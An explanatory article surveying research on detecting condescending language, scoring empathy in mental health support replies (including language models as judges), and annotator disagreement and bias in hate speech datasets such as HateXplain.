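In one story, a blind character named Emily smells fresh coffee and feels "a sense of accomplishment". The sentence would be unremarkable about a sighted character, but a third of participants called it prejudiced because it treats making coffee as a triumph for a blind person.

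### The objection that the label polices kindness

Volunteers who raise money for refugees may well resent a program that calls their leaflets condescending, and the English corpus gives them some grounds for complaint. Its annotators applied the label to a plain headline about McDonald's helping to feed homeless people in Rome, and to a speaker's statement that the biggest problem for refugees was a rule against working. That speaker named a cause of hardship, whereas Pérez-Almendros and her colleagues criticise condescending writers for hiding such causes.

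Pérez-Almendros justifies the label by arguing that good intentions can make condescension more effective. Readers are on guard against insults but accept pity without noticing the inequality it implies. If newspapers keep presenting a group as helpless, readers come to see charity as the natural remedy and don't ask who caused the problem or what the group could do for itself. She bases this argument on research in sociolinguistics and media studies. The classifier experiments don't test it, because a program can match annotators' labels perfectly even if the labelled paragraphs do no harm.

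Phutane and colleagues' ratings are some evidence that kind remarks can hurt. However, they found many of the comments by searching for posts in which disabled people complained about prejudice, so these remarks were likely to have already offended someone. Their participants also distinguished malice from ignorance. When Gemini called a prayer for God to take away someone's wheelchair "extremely malicious", one participant replied that people who say such things just don't realise why someone might need a wheelchair.

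Pérez-Almendros wants a tool that works like a spelling or grammar checker, which a writer can overrule. This answers much of the objection, because about a third of the competition winner's flags were wrong. That is tolerable in private suggestions, but not in a system that deletes posts or reports journalists to their editors.

The comparison with spelling is limited because a misspelt word has a correct form, whereas the best way to correct some condescending remarks may be to leave them unsaid. Smith and colleagues conclude that "It's so inspiring that you can make your own coffee" is difficult to rewrite without losing the compliment.

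It is also unclear who should write the rules for such a checker. The training set's three annotators were European women aged 25 to 35 with postgraduate education, and none was a native English speaker. Pérez-Almendros acknowledges that her team tried to detect condescension towards communities they did not belong to without asking people in those communities what they found condescending, and that this may have been condescending too.

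Standards also change over time. Her thesis cites the literary scholar Daniel Siegel, who found that until the 18th century people were grateful for condescension as a favour from their superiors, and that they began to resent it in the Victorian era. In *DisaBench*, Kim, Tanase and Mallon (2026) had four people with experience of disability judge 525 language model responses, and also found that how harmful particular terms are depends on culture and period.

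Xiang and colleagues worry most about writers who belong to the vulnerable groups themselves. The corpus gives "Refugees are wonderful people" as an example of "the poorer, the merrier", but a refugee might write it in solidarity. The corpus doesn't record who wrote each paragraph, so a classifier trained on it would flag the sentence even when a refugee wrote it.

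## EPITOME: scoring empathy in replies to people in distress

Unlike toxic, dehumanising or condescending text, an unempathetic reply may contain nothing objectionable for a classifier to find. The problem is what the writer left out, such as any sign of noticing that the other person is upset. A classifier can't detect that omission without the message that came before.

*A Computational Approach to Understanding Empathy Expressed in Text-Based Mental Health Support* (Sharma, Miner and colleagues, 2020) introduced EPITOME, a scale for scoring empathy in replies to people in distress. The researchers worked with clinical psychologists to adapt older scales from face-to-face therapy for use in online forums, where most people who reply are untrained volunteers.

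### Three mechanisms, each scored 0, 1 or 2

EPITOME divides empathy into three things a reply can do. The study's examples are all replies to the message "I am about to have an anxiety attack."

| Mechanism | What the reply does | Weak (1) | Strong (2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reaction | Expresses warmth, compassion or concern | "Everything will be fine." | "I feel really sad for you." |
| Interpretation | Communicates an understanding of the person's feelings or experiences | "I understand how you feel." | "This must be terrifying." |
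| Exploration | Asks about feelings or experiences that the person has not mentioned | "What happened?" | "Are you feeling alone right now?" |

Strong versions are more explicit or more specific than weak ones. Describing one's own similar experience also counts as a strong interpretation. A reply gets 0 for any mechanism it lacks, and the three scores add up to a total out of 6.

Now suppose someone writes, "I had a panic attack at work today and everybody saw." Here is how three invented replies should score.

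| Reply | Emotional reaction | Interpretation | Exploration | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm: "It makes me sad to read this. You must have felt so exposed. Are you dreading tomorrow?" | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Coldly practical: "Breathe out for longer than you breathe in. It slows the heart." | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dismissive: "Everybody has bad days. It's not a big deal." | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The practical reply and the dismissive one both score 0, even though the first might help and the second might hurt. Neither is hostile, and Perspective would probably give both a low toxicity score. Sharma and colleagues also give 0 to outright abuse, and suggest using a tool such as Perspective to identify it. A total of 0 can therefore mean useful advice, indifference or an attack. A platform that treated it as a sign of hostility would also punish people who offered useful advice, such as breathing exercises.

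A reply can also be hostile and empathetic at once. "Your colleagues are pigs for staring, and I'm so sad for you" is rude about the colleagues and warm towards the person who wrote in. (Gushing pity could likewise score well here and still count as condescension in the *Don't Patronize Me!* corpus.)

A fact-checker could investigate whether slow breathing affects the heart, but the answer would not change the practical reply's score. "You must have felt so exposed" is also a kind of claim, and only the person who had the panic attack knows whether it is right. EPITOME's annotators could check such guesses only against the post, so a plausible but wrong guess could earn full marks.

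### The data and the model

Sharma and colleagues took their examples from TalkLife, a peer-support network, and from 55 mental health forums on Reddit. They used phone calls and feedback on practice posts to train eight freelancers, who scored 10,143 pairs of posts and replies and highlighted the words they based each score on. Agreement between pairs of annotators averaged a kappa of 0.69, compared with about 0.60 in earlier studies of face-to-face therapy. Strong empathy was fairly rare. On TalkLife, 73% of the replies contained no exploration and under 7% contained a strong emotional reaction.

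The model uses two copies of RoBERTa, one for the post and one for the reply, and each turns its text into a list of vectors. A step called attention then works out how relevant each word of the post is to each word of the reply, and adds a weighted mixture of the post's vectors to the reply's. If *S* stands for the vectors of the seeker's post and *R* for those of the reply, the result is

*H* = *R* + softmax(*R* *S*ᵀ ÷ √768) *S*

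where 768 is the length of each vector and softmax turns the relevance scores into weights that add up to 1. From *H*, the model predicts a score of 0, 1 or 2 and the words that an annotator would highlight. Sharma and colleagues trained a separate model for each mechanism.

The model's F1 scores, averaged over the three levels, were 0.74 for emotional reactions, 0.67 for interpretations and 0.73 for explorations on TalkLife. On Reddit, they were 0.74, 0.63 and 0.73. Accuracy ranged from 79% to 93%, but the highest figure was for explorations on Reddit, where a program that always answered "none" would get about 84%. The model sometimes missed a brief "Sorry to hear that!" at the start of a list of instructions, and it mistook the offer "Do you want to talk?" for an exploration.

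### Whether the model uses the message

The model receives the seeker's post but does not seem to depend on it much. When Sharma and colleagues removed the post, accuracy fell by less than 1.5 percentage points for every mechanism on both sites. The largest drop in F1 was 8 points, for explorations on Reddit, and most of the others were much smaller.

*Empathy Identification Systems are not Accurately Accounting for Context* (Lee, Kummerfeld and colleagues, 2023) took this further with a classifier that never receives the post. It measures how closely each sentence of a reply resembles phrases that EPITOME's annotators highlighted. On the Reddit data, it was more accurate than the EPITOME model for all three mechanisms. Its F1 was about the same for interpretations but much lower for emotional reactions (0.60 against 0.74) and explorations (0.61 against 0.73), so it was worse at distinguishing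 the rarer levels.

They then tried to fool the EPITOME model by inserting a stock phrase, such as "I'm sorry" or "I feel the same way", into each reply in 1,000 casual chats and 1,000 technical support exchanges about the operating system Ubuntu. The model detected an emotional reaction in more than 99% of the altered replies and an exploration in about 98%. It was harder to fool into detecting an interpretation, except with "I feel the same way", which worked 99% of the time. One of the less absurd insertions, "What happened?", is a sensible question to ask someone with a broken computer, but it isn't about feelings in that setting, so the model had no good reason to count it as empathy.

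Lee and colleagues recommend adding test pairs that a model can't score correctly without the post, such as the post "I got promoted!" with the reply "That's terrible, I'm sorry." Today's language models would presumably score that pair correctly. The finding still matters for older research because several teams used the EPITOME model to grade the empathy of their own chatbots.

### What the writer feels and what the recipient feels

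Even a perfect EPITOME classifier would measure only how empathetic a reply looks to an outside reader. In *Modeling Empathy and Distress in Reaction to News Stories*, Buechel, Buffone and colleagues (2018) considered a third party's opinion a weak standard, so they had writers rate their own feelings. Each of 403 people read five news stories, most of them about suffering. After each story, they rated how strongly they felt six emotions that make up the empathy score, such as "tender" and "moved", and eight that make up the distress score, such as "troubled" and "alarmed". Then they wrote about the story as they would to friends, which produced 1,860 usable messages.

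The gold labels in this dataset are the writers' own ratings, so a message that readers find cold still counts as empathetic if its writer felt moved. That makes the labels hard to predict. The best model's predictions correlated at 0.40 with the empathy ratings, accounting for about 16% of the variation, and at 0.44 with the distress ratings. The sentiment analysis workshop WASSA later ran competitions on an enlarged version of the dataset.

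People who feel empathy do not necessarily express it. In *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication* (2026), Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues asked 968 people to comfort a language model playing someone in trouble, for instance after losing a job or a relative. A language model also scored the conversations. Participants' answers to questionnaires about their general empathy explained at most 0.4% of the variation in their scores. Afterwards, 87% thought they had shown understanding "quite a bit" or "very much", but the scoring model rated only 9% that highly.

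*Are You Really Empathic?* (2025) found that speakers' impressions of a listener did not vary significantly with what the listener felt at the time, but did vary with the listener's general disposition. The finding about disposition seems to conflict with Kumar and colleagues' result, but their experiment measured the outcome with a model's score for typed messages rather than speakers' own impressions.

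Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the empathy a reply expresses may differ from the empathy its recipient perceives. They did not collect recipients' ratings because asking people in distress to grade the replies they get is difficult and ethically risky. Other researchers choose annotators who resemble the recipients. *Empathy Applicability Modeling for General Health Queries* (2026) used lay annotators for medical questions because patients and clinicians often disagree about how empathetic a clinician was.

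### Language models as judges

The gap between 87% and 9% is only as trustworthy as the judge that produced the second figure. The same team had tested such judges in an earlier study, *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025). They took 50 conversations from each of four datasets, including the Reddit part of EPITOME and a pilot of their own experiment, Lend an Ear. Three communication experts, all co-authors of the study, answered 21 questions about these conversations, such as how far the supporter gave unsolicited advice. The researchers compared the experts' answers with those of crowd workers and three language models. Each model received a guide to empathic communication and three examples that the experts had scored.

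The table gives Gemini 2.5 Pro's results for EPITOME and Lend an Ear. The measure is a weighted kappa, in which a disagreement of two points on the scale counts four times as much as a disagreement of one.

| | Between experts (median) | Experts and Gemini | Experts and crowd |
|---|---|---|---|
| **EPITOME** | | | |
| Emotional reactions | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Interpretations | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.37 |
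| Explorations | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| **Lend an Ear** | | | |
| Validating emotions | 0.39 | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| Demonstrating understanding | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.14 |
| Encouraging elaboration | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.43 |
| Unsolicited advice | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| Turning the focus to oneself | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.37 |
| Dismissing emotions | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.12 |

Across all 21 questions, median agreement was 0.58 between experts, 0.60 between the experts and Gemini, and 0.33 between the experts and the crowd. Gemini's slightly higher figure doesn't show that it is a better judge than an expert. The researchers compared Gemini with the median of the three experts' ratings, which smooths out any one expert's unusual scores, but compared the experts with one another in pairs. Gemini also had the experts' examples to copy.

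The experts agreed most about behaviour that is visible in the text, such as asking a question or giving advice, and much less about whether a reply shows understanding. For interpretations, the crowd column refers to the annotators Sharma and colleagues trained. Those annotators saw a strong interpretation in 50% of the replies, while the experts saw one in 20% of the same replies.

Some of that difference probably comes from the definition. In one case, an annotator highlighted "I reconnected with an old friend" as evidence of understanding, while the experts chose "Being alone is difficult." EPITOME's rules give credit for describing a similar experience, but the experts had received only a brief overview of the rules. *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using LLM-Based Assessments* (2026) suggests that training can help. Psychology students in that study learned the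 coding scheme first, and they agreed with a language model more on interpretation than on any other part of the empathy scale.

The models did worst on dismissed emotions. All three had agreement of 0.17 or less with the experts, with every style of prompt tested. In one conversation a supporter wrote, "Yea, we all wish things were different", which the experts considered dismissive because it treats the other person's trouble as nothing special. Four crowd workers put the remark in four different categories, one of which was validating emotions. In *Discourse Diversity in Multi-Turn Empathic Dialogue* (2026), a newer open model reached agreement of 0.35, which only equals the agreement between the two experts who agreed least.

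This weakness matters because Lend an Ear, unlike EPITOME, has separate questions that could distinguish the practical reply about breathing from the dismissive one about bad days. A platform looking for only the hurtful replies would rely on the question that models answer worst.

Two other tests show further limits. In *SPLIT* (2026), which compares English and Ukrainian replies, ratings from a panel of models agreed weakly with people's ratings on empathy and not at all on whether a reply suited its cultural setting. In *EmplifAI* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a GPT model's Japanese medical dialogues an average of 5 out of 5 for general empathy. Full marks for every dialogue can't show which ones are better, and Gemini's scores for this GPT model did not match those of crowd workers.

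Researchers also have to stop a model that judges empathy from confusing it with truth. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) prompts a model to score empathy from 1 to 5 without confusing it with correctness, safety or detail. A tender reply with dangerous medical advice could therefore score a 5. The lowest score covers both blunt or detached replies and replies that invalidate someone's feelings, so this scale can't separate coldness from dismissal either.

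### Whether the scores reward phrasing

One objection to all these scores is that anyone can learn the phrases, and language models have. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) compared three models' replies to 101 Reddit posts with replies written by people with a background in psychology. Around 90% of the models' replies and 61% of the human replies contained the same sequence, paraphrasing the problem and validating the feelings before moving on to advice or information. Readers still rated the models' replies as more empathetic, with averages of 4.1 to 4.2 against 3.7 for the human replies.

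The same phrase may also score well on one scale and badly on the other. "I have panic attacks too, and they terrify me" is a strong interpretation in EPITOME, but could lose points in Lend an Ear for turning the focus to oneself. About 17% of the human replies mentioned the replier's own experience, and none of the models' replies did. If both scales measured understanding directly, mentioning one's own experience would probably affect both scores similarly.

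Kumar and colleagues reply, in effect, that using the phrases is a skill worth having. In their 2026 experiment, some participants got feedback from an AI coach between conversations. Of these, 22% improved by more than measurement error could explain, compared with 3% of those without coaching. The coach taught the same behaviours that the judge scored, so some improvement was likely. But 150 outside raters also preferred the higher-scoring conversation 73% of the time when the scores were 5 points apart, and 93% of the time when they were 10 points apart. When the gap was 1 point, their choices were no better than chance. These results don't show that anyone felt comforted, because the partner in every conversation was a language model.

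Evidence from real recipients is mixed. In 235,000 TalkLife exchanges scored by Sharma and colleagues' model, strongly empathetic replies received 45% more likes than unempathetic ones, and seekers were 79% more likely to follow someone after a reply that scored at least 1. Strong explorations got 44% fewer likes but 47% more replies, perhaps because people answer a question instead of liking it. These are correlations, and given what Lee and colleagues found, they may show only that people like stock phrases. If so, a phrase such as "I'm sorry, that sounds awful" is probably worth sending when a volunteer has nothing better to say.

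In *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026), some users of exercise-coaching chatbots rated the deliberately unempathetic version as the most empathetic. However, a model's EPITOME scores correlated with users' reports of, for example, whether they intended to follow the advice. The study concludes from this that users benefit from empathy even when they struggle to recognise it.

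One of the four datasets in the 2025 study allows the most direct comparison, because it includes ratings from the people who had shared their troubles. Their agreement with the experts was 0.11, compared with 0.33 with the crowd workers. Kumar and colleagues suspect that recipients and crowd workers both rate generously, which could make their scores similar even if they understand empathy differently. Even so, there is little reason to treat the experts' scores, or those of models that imitate them, as the right answer to whether a reply made its recipient feel understood.

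Information outside the text also affects how empathetic a reply seems. Gueorguieva and colleagues cite several experiments in which people perceived a reply as less empathetic when told that an AI had written it, whether or not one had.

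## HateXplain: why people disagree about the labels

Most of the classifiers described so far learned from gold labels that hid disagreements between annotators. HateXplain, a dataset of social media posts, includes every annotator's answer along with the majority label. Other researchers have used those answers to study where people disagree and to argue about whether the outvoted annotators were wrong.

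### Three readers for each post

In *HateXplain*, Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020) collected 9,055 posts from Twitter and 11,093 from Gab, a social network with many far-right users. They searched for posts containing words from lists of abusive terms, and left out any with links, pictures or videos because annotators might have needed to see these. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks, then labelled the posts as hateful, offensive or normal. The researchers kept the 253 most accurate of the 621 workers in a trial round.

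Three workers read each post, and the majority's answer became the gold label. If the majority called a post hateful or offensive, the workers also highlighted the words that justified the label, which averaged between five and six per post.

| Gold label | Twitter | Gab |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 708 | 5,227 |
| Offensive | 2,328 | 3,152 |
| Normal | 5,770 | 2,044 |
| None (all three disagreed) | 249 | 670 |

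The annotators' agreement was only moderate, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.46, though Mathew and colleagues point out that earlier hate speech datasets had much lower figures. They could have raised agreement by merging "hateful" and "offensive", as many earlier datasets did, but they kept the two apart because plenty of language is crude without being hateful, such as the words for women in many rap lyrics. A system that can't tell the difference would be unusable on a real platform.

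The highlights were meant to train models to rely on the same words as people. When Mathew and colleagues trained BERT on the highlights as well as the labels, its accuracy rose only from 69.0% to 69.8%. It got better at telling hostile posts about a group from normal posts about the same group, with its combined AUC for ten groups rising from 0.76 to 0.81. Strangely, the words it relied on matched the annotators' highlights slightly less well than when it was trained on the labels alone.

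### One outvoted annotator

In an invented example, three annotators label the post "Typical Swedes, too thick to run a bath." Two call it hateful because it insults people for their nationality. The third calls it offensive because they think it is just a stupid joke. The gold label is "hateful". A post calling for Swedes to be shot, which all three annotators found hateful, gets the same label, so the gold labels alone don't distinguish the two posts.

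The vote also affects what a classifier learns. In ordinary training, the penalty for a post is −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability that the model gives to the gold label. A model that gives the post a 67% probability of being hateful and a 33% probability of being offensive matches the annotators' split, but its penalty is still −ln(0.67), or about 0.40. The penalty falls to zero only if the model gives "hateful" a probability of 100%, so training pushes it towards 100% even though the annotators disagreed.

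One alternative is to train on "soft labels", which record the share of annotators who chose each answer. The penalty is then the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model's probabilities *q* are from the annotators' shares *p*:

Σ *p* ln(*p* ÷ *q*), summed over the labels that at least one annotator chose

For the post about Swedes, a model that answers 67% hateful and 33% offensive now has a penalty of zero. One that answers 98% hateful, 1% offensive and 1% normal has a penalty of

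0.67 × ln(0.67 ÷ 0.98) + 0.33 × ln(0.33 ÷ 0.01) ≈ 0.90

A single annotator can also change the result of a majority vote. If one of the two annotators who chose "hateful" had chosen "offensive" instead, the gold label would have been "offensive". If one had chosen "normal", the post would have joined the 919 without a majority. Mathew and colleagues left those posts out of their analysis, although two of the three annotators had labelled each one "hateful" or "offensive".

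### What happens on disputed posts

Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, examined the annotators' individual answers and found that at least one annotator dissented on 48.7% of the training posts. On 405 (42.6%) of the 950 disputed posts in the test set, annotators disagreed only about whether the post was hateful or offensive.

Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that disagreement is concentrated at the boundary between offensive and hateful. Disputes of this kind are certainly a large share of the total, but in each of the other 545 cases at least one annotator had called the post normal, so people more often disagreed about whether a post was hostile at all. The significance test in the paper is also for something slightly different, whether disputes are more common under some gold labels than others. They are, since annotators disagreed about 67.9%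 of the offensive posts, 50.5% of the hateful ones and 35.5% of the normal ones. This is roughly what one would expect if the labels form a scale, because "offensive" is in the middle and annotators can depart from it in either direction.

The researchers then trained three versions of BERT. One used the majority's labels and another used soft labels. The third had a separate output for each of the 106 annotators who had labelled at least 50 training posts, and averaged those outputs to make its prediction.

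| | Majority labels | Soft labels | Annotators modelled separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unanimous posts | 80.1% | 80.2% | 82.6% |
| Accuracy on disputed posts | 57.9% | 57.7% | 54.5% |
| Gap, in percentage points | 22.2 | 22.5 | 28.1 |
| Accuracy on disputed posts with the gold label "offensive" | 45.4% | 46.2% | 24.5% |
| Average confidence when wrong about a hateful/offensive dispute | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.50 |

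Modelling the annotators separately widened the gap, although it was meant to preserve minority views. Muhumuza and colleagues suggest that averaging the outputs may have removed those views again.

"Accuracy" here means agreement with the majority label, which makes the gap less alarming. One of a post's own three annotators, picked at random and scored the same way, would be right on every unanimous post and on two-thirds of the disputed ones, a gap of 33 points. Any system that resembles a human annotator will therefore do worse on disputed posts. The model trained on majority labels scored below 67% on disputed posts, but 29.1% of its answers there matched the outvoted annotator, so about seven in ten of the answers counted as errors were ones that an annotator had also given.

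Its confidence is a more serious problem. When it was wrong about a hateful/offensive dispute, it gave its answer an average probability of 0.71, so a platform would have had little warning that people disagreed about the post. The model with separate annotators was less accurate, but its average probability was also lower, at 0.50. A platform could use low probabilities to decide which posts to send to a human moderator.

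Muhumuza and colleagues also examined whether the disputes were careless mistakes. If annotators had misread a post, they would presumably have highlighted different words. The researchers measured each pair's overlap by dividing the number of words both annotators highlighted by the number at least one of them highlighted. If one annotator highlights "Swedes, too thick" and another only "too thick", the overlap is 2 ÷ 3, or about 0.67. In hateful/offensive disputes, 58.2% of the pairs who chose different labels had an overlap above 0.5, and some had highlighted exactly the same words. The average overlap for these pairs was about the same as for pairs who chose the same label.

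This suggests that people saw the same insult but disagreed about how to label it. The evidence is weaker than it seems, though, because Mathew and colleagues could not always get the original annotator to do the highlighting, so some highlights may come from someone other than the person who chose the label. Highlights would also overlap heavily in short posts with one obvious insult, whatever the annotators were thinking.

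### Grouping annotators who think alike

In *Beyond Majority Voting*, published a month earlier, Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic about modelling annotators. They work with groups of like-minded annotators, so a person who labelled only a few posts doesn't need a separate model. The procedure has four steps.

1. For each pair of annotators, calculate Cohen's kappa on the posts that both have labelled.
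2. Treat 1 − kappa as the distance between them, so that people who usually agree are close together.
3. Sort the annotators into a few clusters, usually three, with a standard algorithm called k-means.
4. Take a majority vote within each cluster, train a model to predict each cluster's label, and let the clusters' predictions vote on the final answer.

The researchers tested this on 40 datasets in 18 languages, 13 of them for hate speech. In seven of those 13, the same three or four people had labelled every post, so each "cluster" was a single person. The other six, an English dataset from Gab and five *AfriHate* languages, can be used to compare clusters with individuals. The results below are the published F1 scores averaged over those six datasets. A model trained on ordinary majority labels scored 64.3.

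| How the model combines views | Individual annotators | Clusters |
|---|---|---|
| A separate model for each | 62.3 | 70.4 |
| One model that treats each view as an extra label | 60.3 | 73.6 |
| One shared model with a separate output for each | 71.5 | 72.1 |

Clusters did better than individuals in every row, but only slightly better in the last, whose design is closest to the one Muhumuza and colleagues tried.

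The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Belay and colleagues did not test HateXplain, and they report one score for each dataset, with no separate score for disputed posts. A method can raise that score by doing better on posts that annotators agree about, just as modelling annotators separately improved accuracy on HateXplain's unanimous posts. Both studies also score every answer against the majority's label, so neither can show that a model has captured the minority's view.

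They do differ on whether modelling individual annotators helps overall. On HateXplain it made almost no difference (68.8% accuracy, compared with 69.1% for majority labels), while the last row of the table shows a lead of about seven points over majority labels. Part of that lead comes from a poor baseline on the English dataset, where the majority-label model scored 47.4, about what a program would get by calling every post harmless. Without that dataset, the lead falls to about four points.

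Testing the clusters on HateXplain's disputed posts would help settle the matter, but it might be difficult. If all 253 annotators took part, an average pair labeled only about two of the same posts, which is far too few to calculate a kappa.

### One rule or many opinions

Whether a dissenting label is a mistake depends on what the annotators were asked to do. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger et al., 2021) describes two approaches. In the *prescriptive* approach, researchers set one definition, and annotators apply it even if they disagree with it. In the *descriptive* approach, annotators give their own opinions, so the dataset works like a survey.

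If the instructions say that any insult based on nationality is hateful, the annotator who called the post about Swedes offensive rather than hateful either made a mistake or found a gap in the rule, such as not saying whether it covers jokes. If the instructions instead ask, "Do you personally find this hateful?", the same answer is wrong only if the annotator misread the post or pressed the wrong button. A majority vote makes some sense with the first instructions because it can remove mistakes, but with the second it discards the personal judgments the researchers set out to collect.

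Röttger and his colleagues recommend that researchers choose one approach and document it. *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2023) gives content moderation as an example of a task that suits the prescriptive approach. That seems right, since people whose posts are removed can reasonably expect the platform to have a rule and apply it to everyone.

HateXplain falls between the two approaches. Mathew and colleagues gave their annotators definitions and examples and selected them for accuracy, which implies that there were right answers. But they also used a large crowd, and Wang and colleagues argue in their survey of 135 datasets that the prescriptive approach suits small, hand-picked groups who can train together and discuss hard cases. It is therefore hard to tell whether a dissenting label in HateXplain reflects a different view of hate or a different reading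 of the instructions. Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge that three answers per post are too few to separate real differences of opinion from noise.

Most dataset creators reduce the annotators' answers to one label anyway. In Wang and colleagues' survey, 48 datasets use a simple majority, 27 bring in extra annotators, eight settle disagreements in meetings, and nine discard the disputed posts. Discarding these posts makes a dataset look cleaner by removing the cases that are hardest to classify.

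### Separating the comment from the annotator

A majority vote counts every annotator's judgement equally, although some people call far more things hateful than others do. The Measuring Hate Speech project tries to correct for this. According to its catalogue entry, *Measuring Hate Speech*, 7,912 annotators judged 39,565 social media comments. They answered ten questions about each comment, on topics such as respect, insult, violence, dehumanisation, genocide and whether it was hate speech.

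*Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (2020) is the project's main paper on combining these answers. Rasch models come from educational testing, where a pupil's chance of answering correctly depends on both the pupil's ability and the difficulty of the question. A "faceted" model adds the strictness of whoever is marking. For a yes-or-no question about a comment, it can be written as

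ln(*P* ÷ (1 − *P*)) = *h* + *s* − *d*

Here *P* is the probability that the annotator answers yes, *h* is the severity of the comment, and *s* is the strictness of the annotator, meaning how readily that person answers yes. The last term, *d*, is the difficulty of the question, or how bad a comment has to be before people answer yes. It would be higher for a question about genocide than for one about insults. For questions with several ratings, the left side becomes the log odds of choosing rating *k* over the rating below it, and the model subtracts another term for the difficulty of that step:

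ln(*P*ₖ ÷ *P*ₖ₋₁) = *h* + *s* − *d* − *t*ₖ

Suppose a comment has a severity of 1 and the question "Is this hate speech?" has a difficulty of 0.5. For a strict annotator with *s* = 1, the right side of the yes-or-no formula is 1 + 1 − 0.5 = 1.5, so the probability of a yes is 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^−1.5), or about 82%. For a lenient annotator with *s* = −1, the right side is −0.5 and the probability is about 38%.

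If three annotators labeled the comment by majority vote, three strict ones would call it hate speech about 91% of the time, and three lenient ones about 32% of the time. The gold label would therefore depend heavily on which annotators were assigned. The Rasch model avoids this by estimating all the severities, strictnesses and difficulties together, finding the values that best explain all the answers. A yes from a lenient annotator then counts as stronger evidence than a yes from a strict one.

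The result is a continuous score from supportive comments to severe hate, with no need for a sharp line between "offensive" and "hateful". *The Measuring Hate Speech Corpus* (2022) describes classifiers that take an annotator's estimated strictness as an extra input and predict how someone that strict would answer.

The correction compares annotators with one another, so it can't detect a prejudice they all share. The simple form above also gives each annotator the same level of strictness for every kind of comment, but there is evidence that people's strictness varies with the kind of comment.

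### Who does the labelling

Some of this evidence comes from research on African American English. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) found that features of the dialect were correlated with higher toxicity ratings in several widely used datasets. Models trained on those datasets learned the same association. They were up to twice as likely to label tweets as offensive if they were in African American English or came from people who identified themselves as African American. In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) trained classifiers on five sets of labelled tweets and found racial bias in all of them.

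Sap and colleagues proposed telling annotators about a tweet's dialect or its author's likely race before they label it. Mozilla's *AI trained to identify hate speech*, an entry in a database of AI harms, quotes a Vox report that people with more information about the author were significantly less likely to label a tweet potentially offensive. Bias against tweets associated with Black speech fell by 11%. When a little information changes how people label a tweet, the original label looks more like a misunderstanding than a difference of values.

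Annotators' labels also vary with their values. Sap and another group of colleagues asked politically and demographically diverse participants to rate posts with anti-Black language, African American English or vulgar words. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), they report that more conservative participants, and those who scored high on a scale of racist beliefs, were less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic and more likely to rate African American English as toxic. Such an annotator would be lenient about one kind of post and strict about the other, so a Rasch model with a single strictness value might score them as average and leave both biases uncorrected.

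Users of most datasets have no way to check for this. Wang and colleagues found that 78 of their 135 datasets reported nothing about their annotators. Thirty-three gave the annotators' ages, 33 their genders and 18 their level of education, but only three mentioned their politics, one of the factors that *Annotators with Attitudes* links to the labels. HateXplain has no demographic information about its annotators either, so nobody can test whether the people who chose "offensive" over "hateful" differ from the rest in background or belief.

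### Reclaimed slurs

One possible remedy is to recruit annotators from the groups that the posts are about. Muhumuza and colleagues recommend this, but with proper pay, warnings and mental health support, since the annotators would be reading abuse about themselves. Such annotators also won't necessarily agree with each other.

Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, studied slurs that some members of the targeted groups have reclaimed as signs of friendship or pride. They selected 100 posts each for the n-word, the b-word and the f-word (here a slur for gay men) from Twitter and existing datasets. The 21 annotators were Black people, LGBTQIA+ people and women, recruited through networks for people in AI research. Each labelled posts for a slur reclaimed within their own community, judging, among other things, whether the slur was derogatory and whom it was aimed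 at. They also said whether a moderation system should report the post as hate speech, first imagining that the author belonged to the group and then that the author did not.

Agreement was low on every question. The highest alpha for any slur was 0.33, on whether the b-word was derogatory. The table shows the figures for the reporting question and the average gap between the share of annotators who would report a post and Perspective's identity attack score for it.

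| | Agreement, author in the group | Agreement, author outside it | Gap from Perspective, author in the group | Gap from Perspective, author outside it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f-word | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| b-word | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| n-word | 0.17 | −0.06 | 0.42 | 0.14 |

Alpha may be −0.06 for the n-word only because annotators wanted to report nearly every such post by an outsider. Like kappa, alpha can be low despite high agreement when one answer is very common. But annotators also understood some posts very differently. One tweet used the b-word about people who want "a lemonade moment". One annotator thought the tweet referred to Beyoncé, who has an album called *Lemonade*, and another found it meaningless.

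Chance and colleagues interviewed seven of the annotators and heard how much personal history mattered. One trans participant did not feel entitled to reclaim the f-word, which they saw as belonging to gay men. Another participant had grown up in Nigeria, where other slurs were more common than the n-word.

For posts with the n-word, Perspective's scores are closer to what annotators would want if the author were not Black. The average gap between its score and the share of annotators who would want the post reported is 0.14 in that case, and 0.42 if the author is Black. Perspective never scored a post with the n-word below 0.40. It also gave a high score to a British-sounding remark about smoking 20 cigarettes at once, because the slang word for cigarettes is also a slur. The exact gaps are harder to interpret, since Perspective was not built to predict that share.

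Chance and colleagues conclude that belonging to a group does not by itself make someone's labels a reliable gold standard. Their sample is small and unusual, and they gave the annotators no training because they assumed people in the field already understood the importance of good labels. Training would probably have raised agreement on the more technical questions, but it seems less likely to have settled whether a trans woman can reclaim the f-word.

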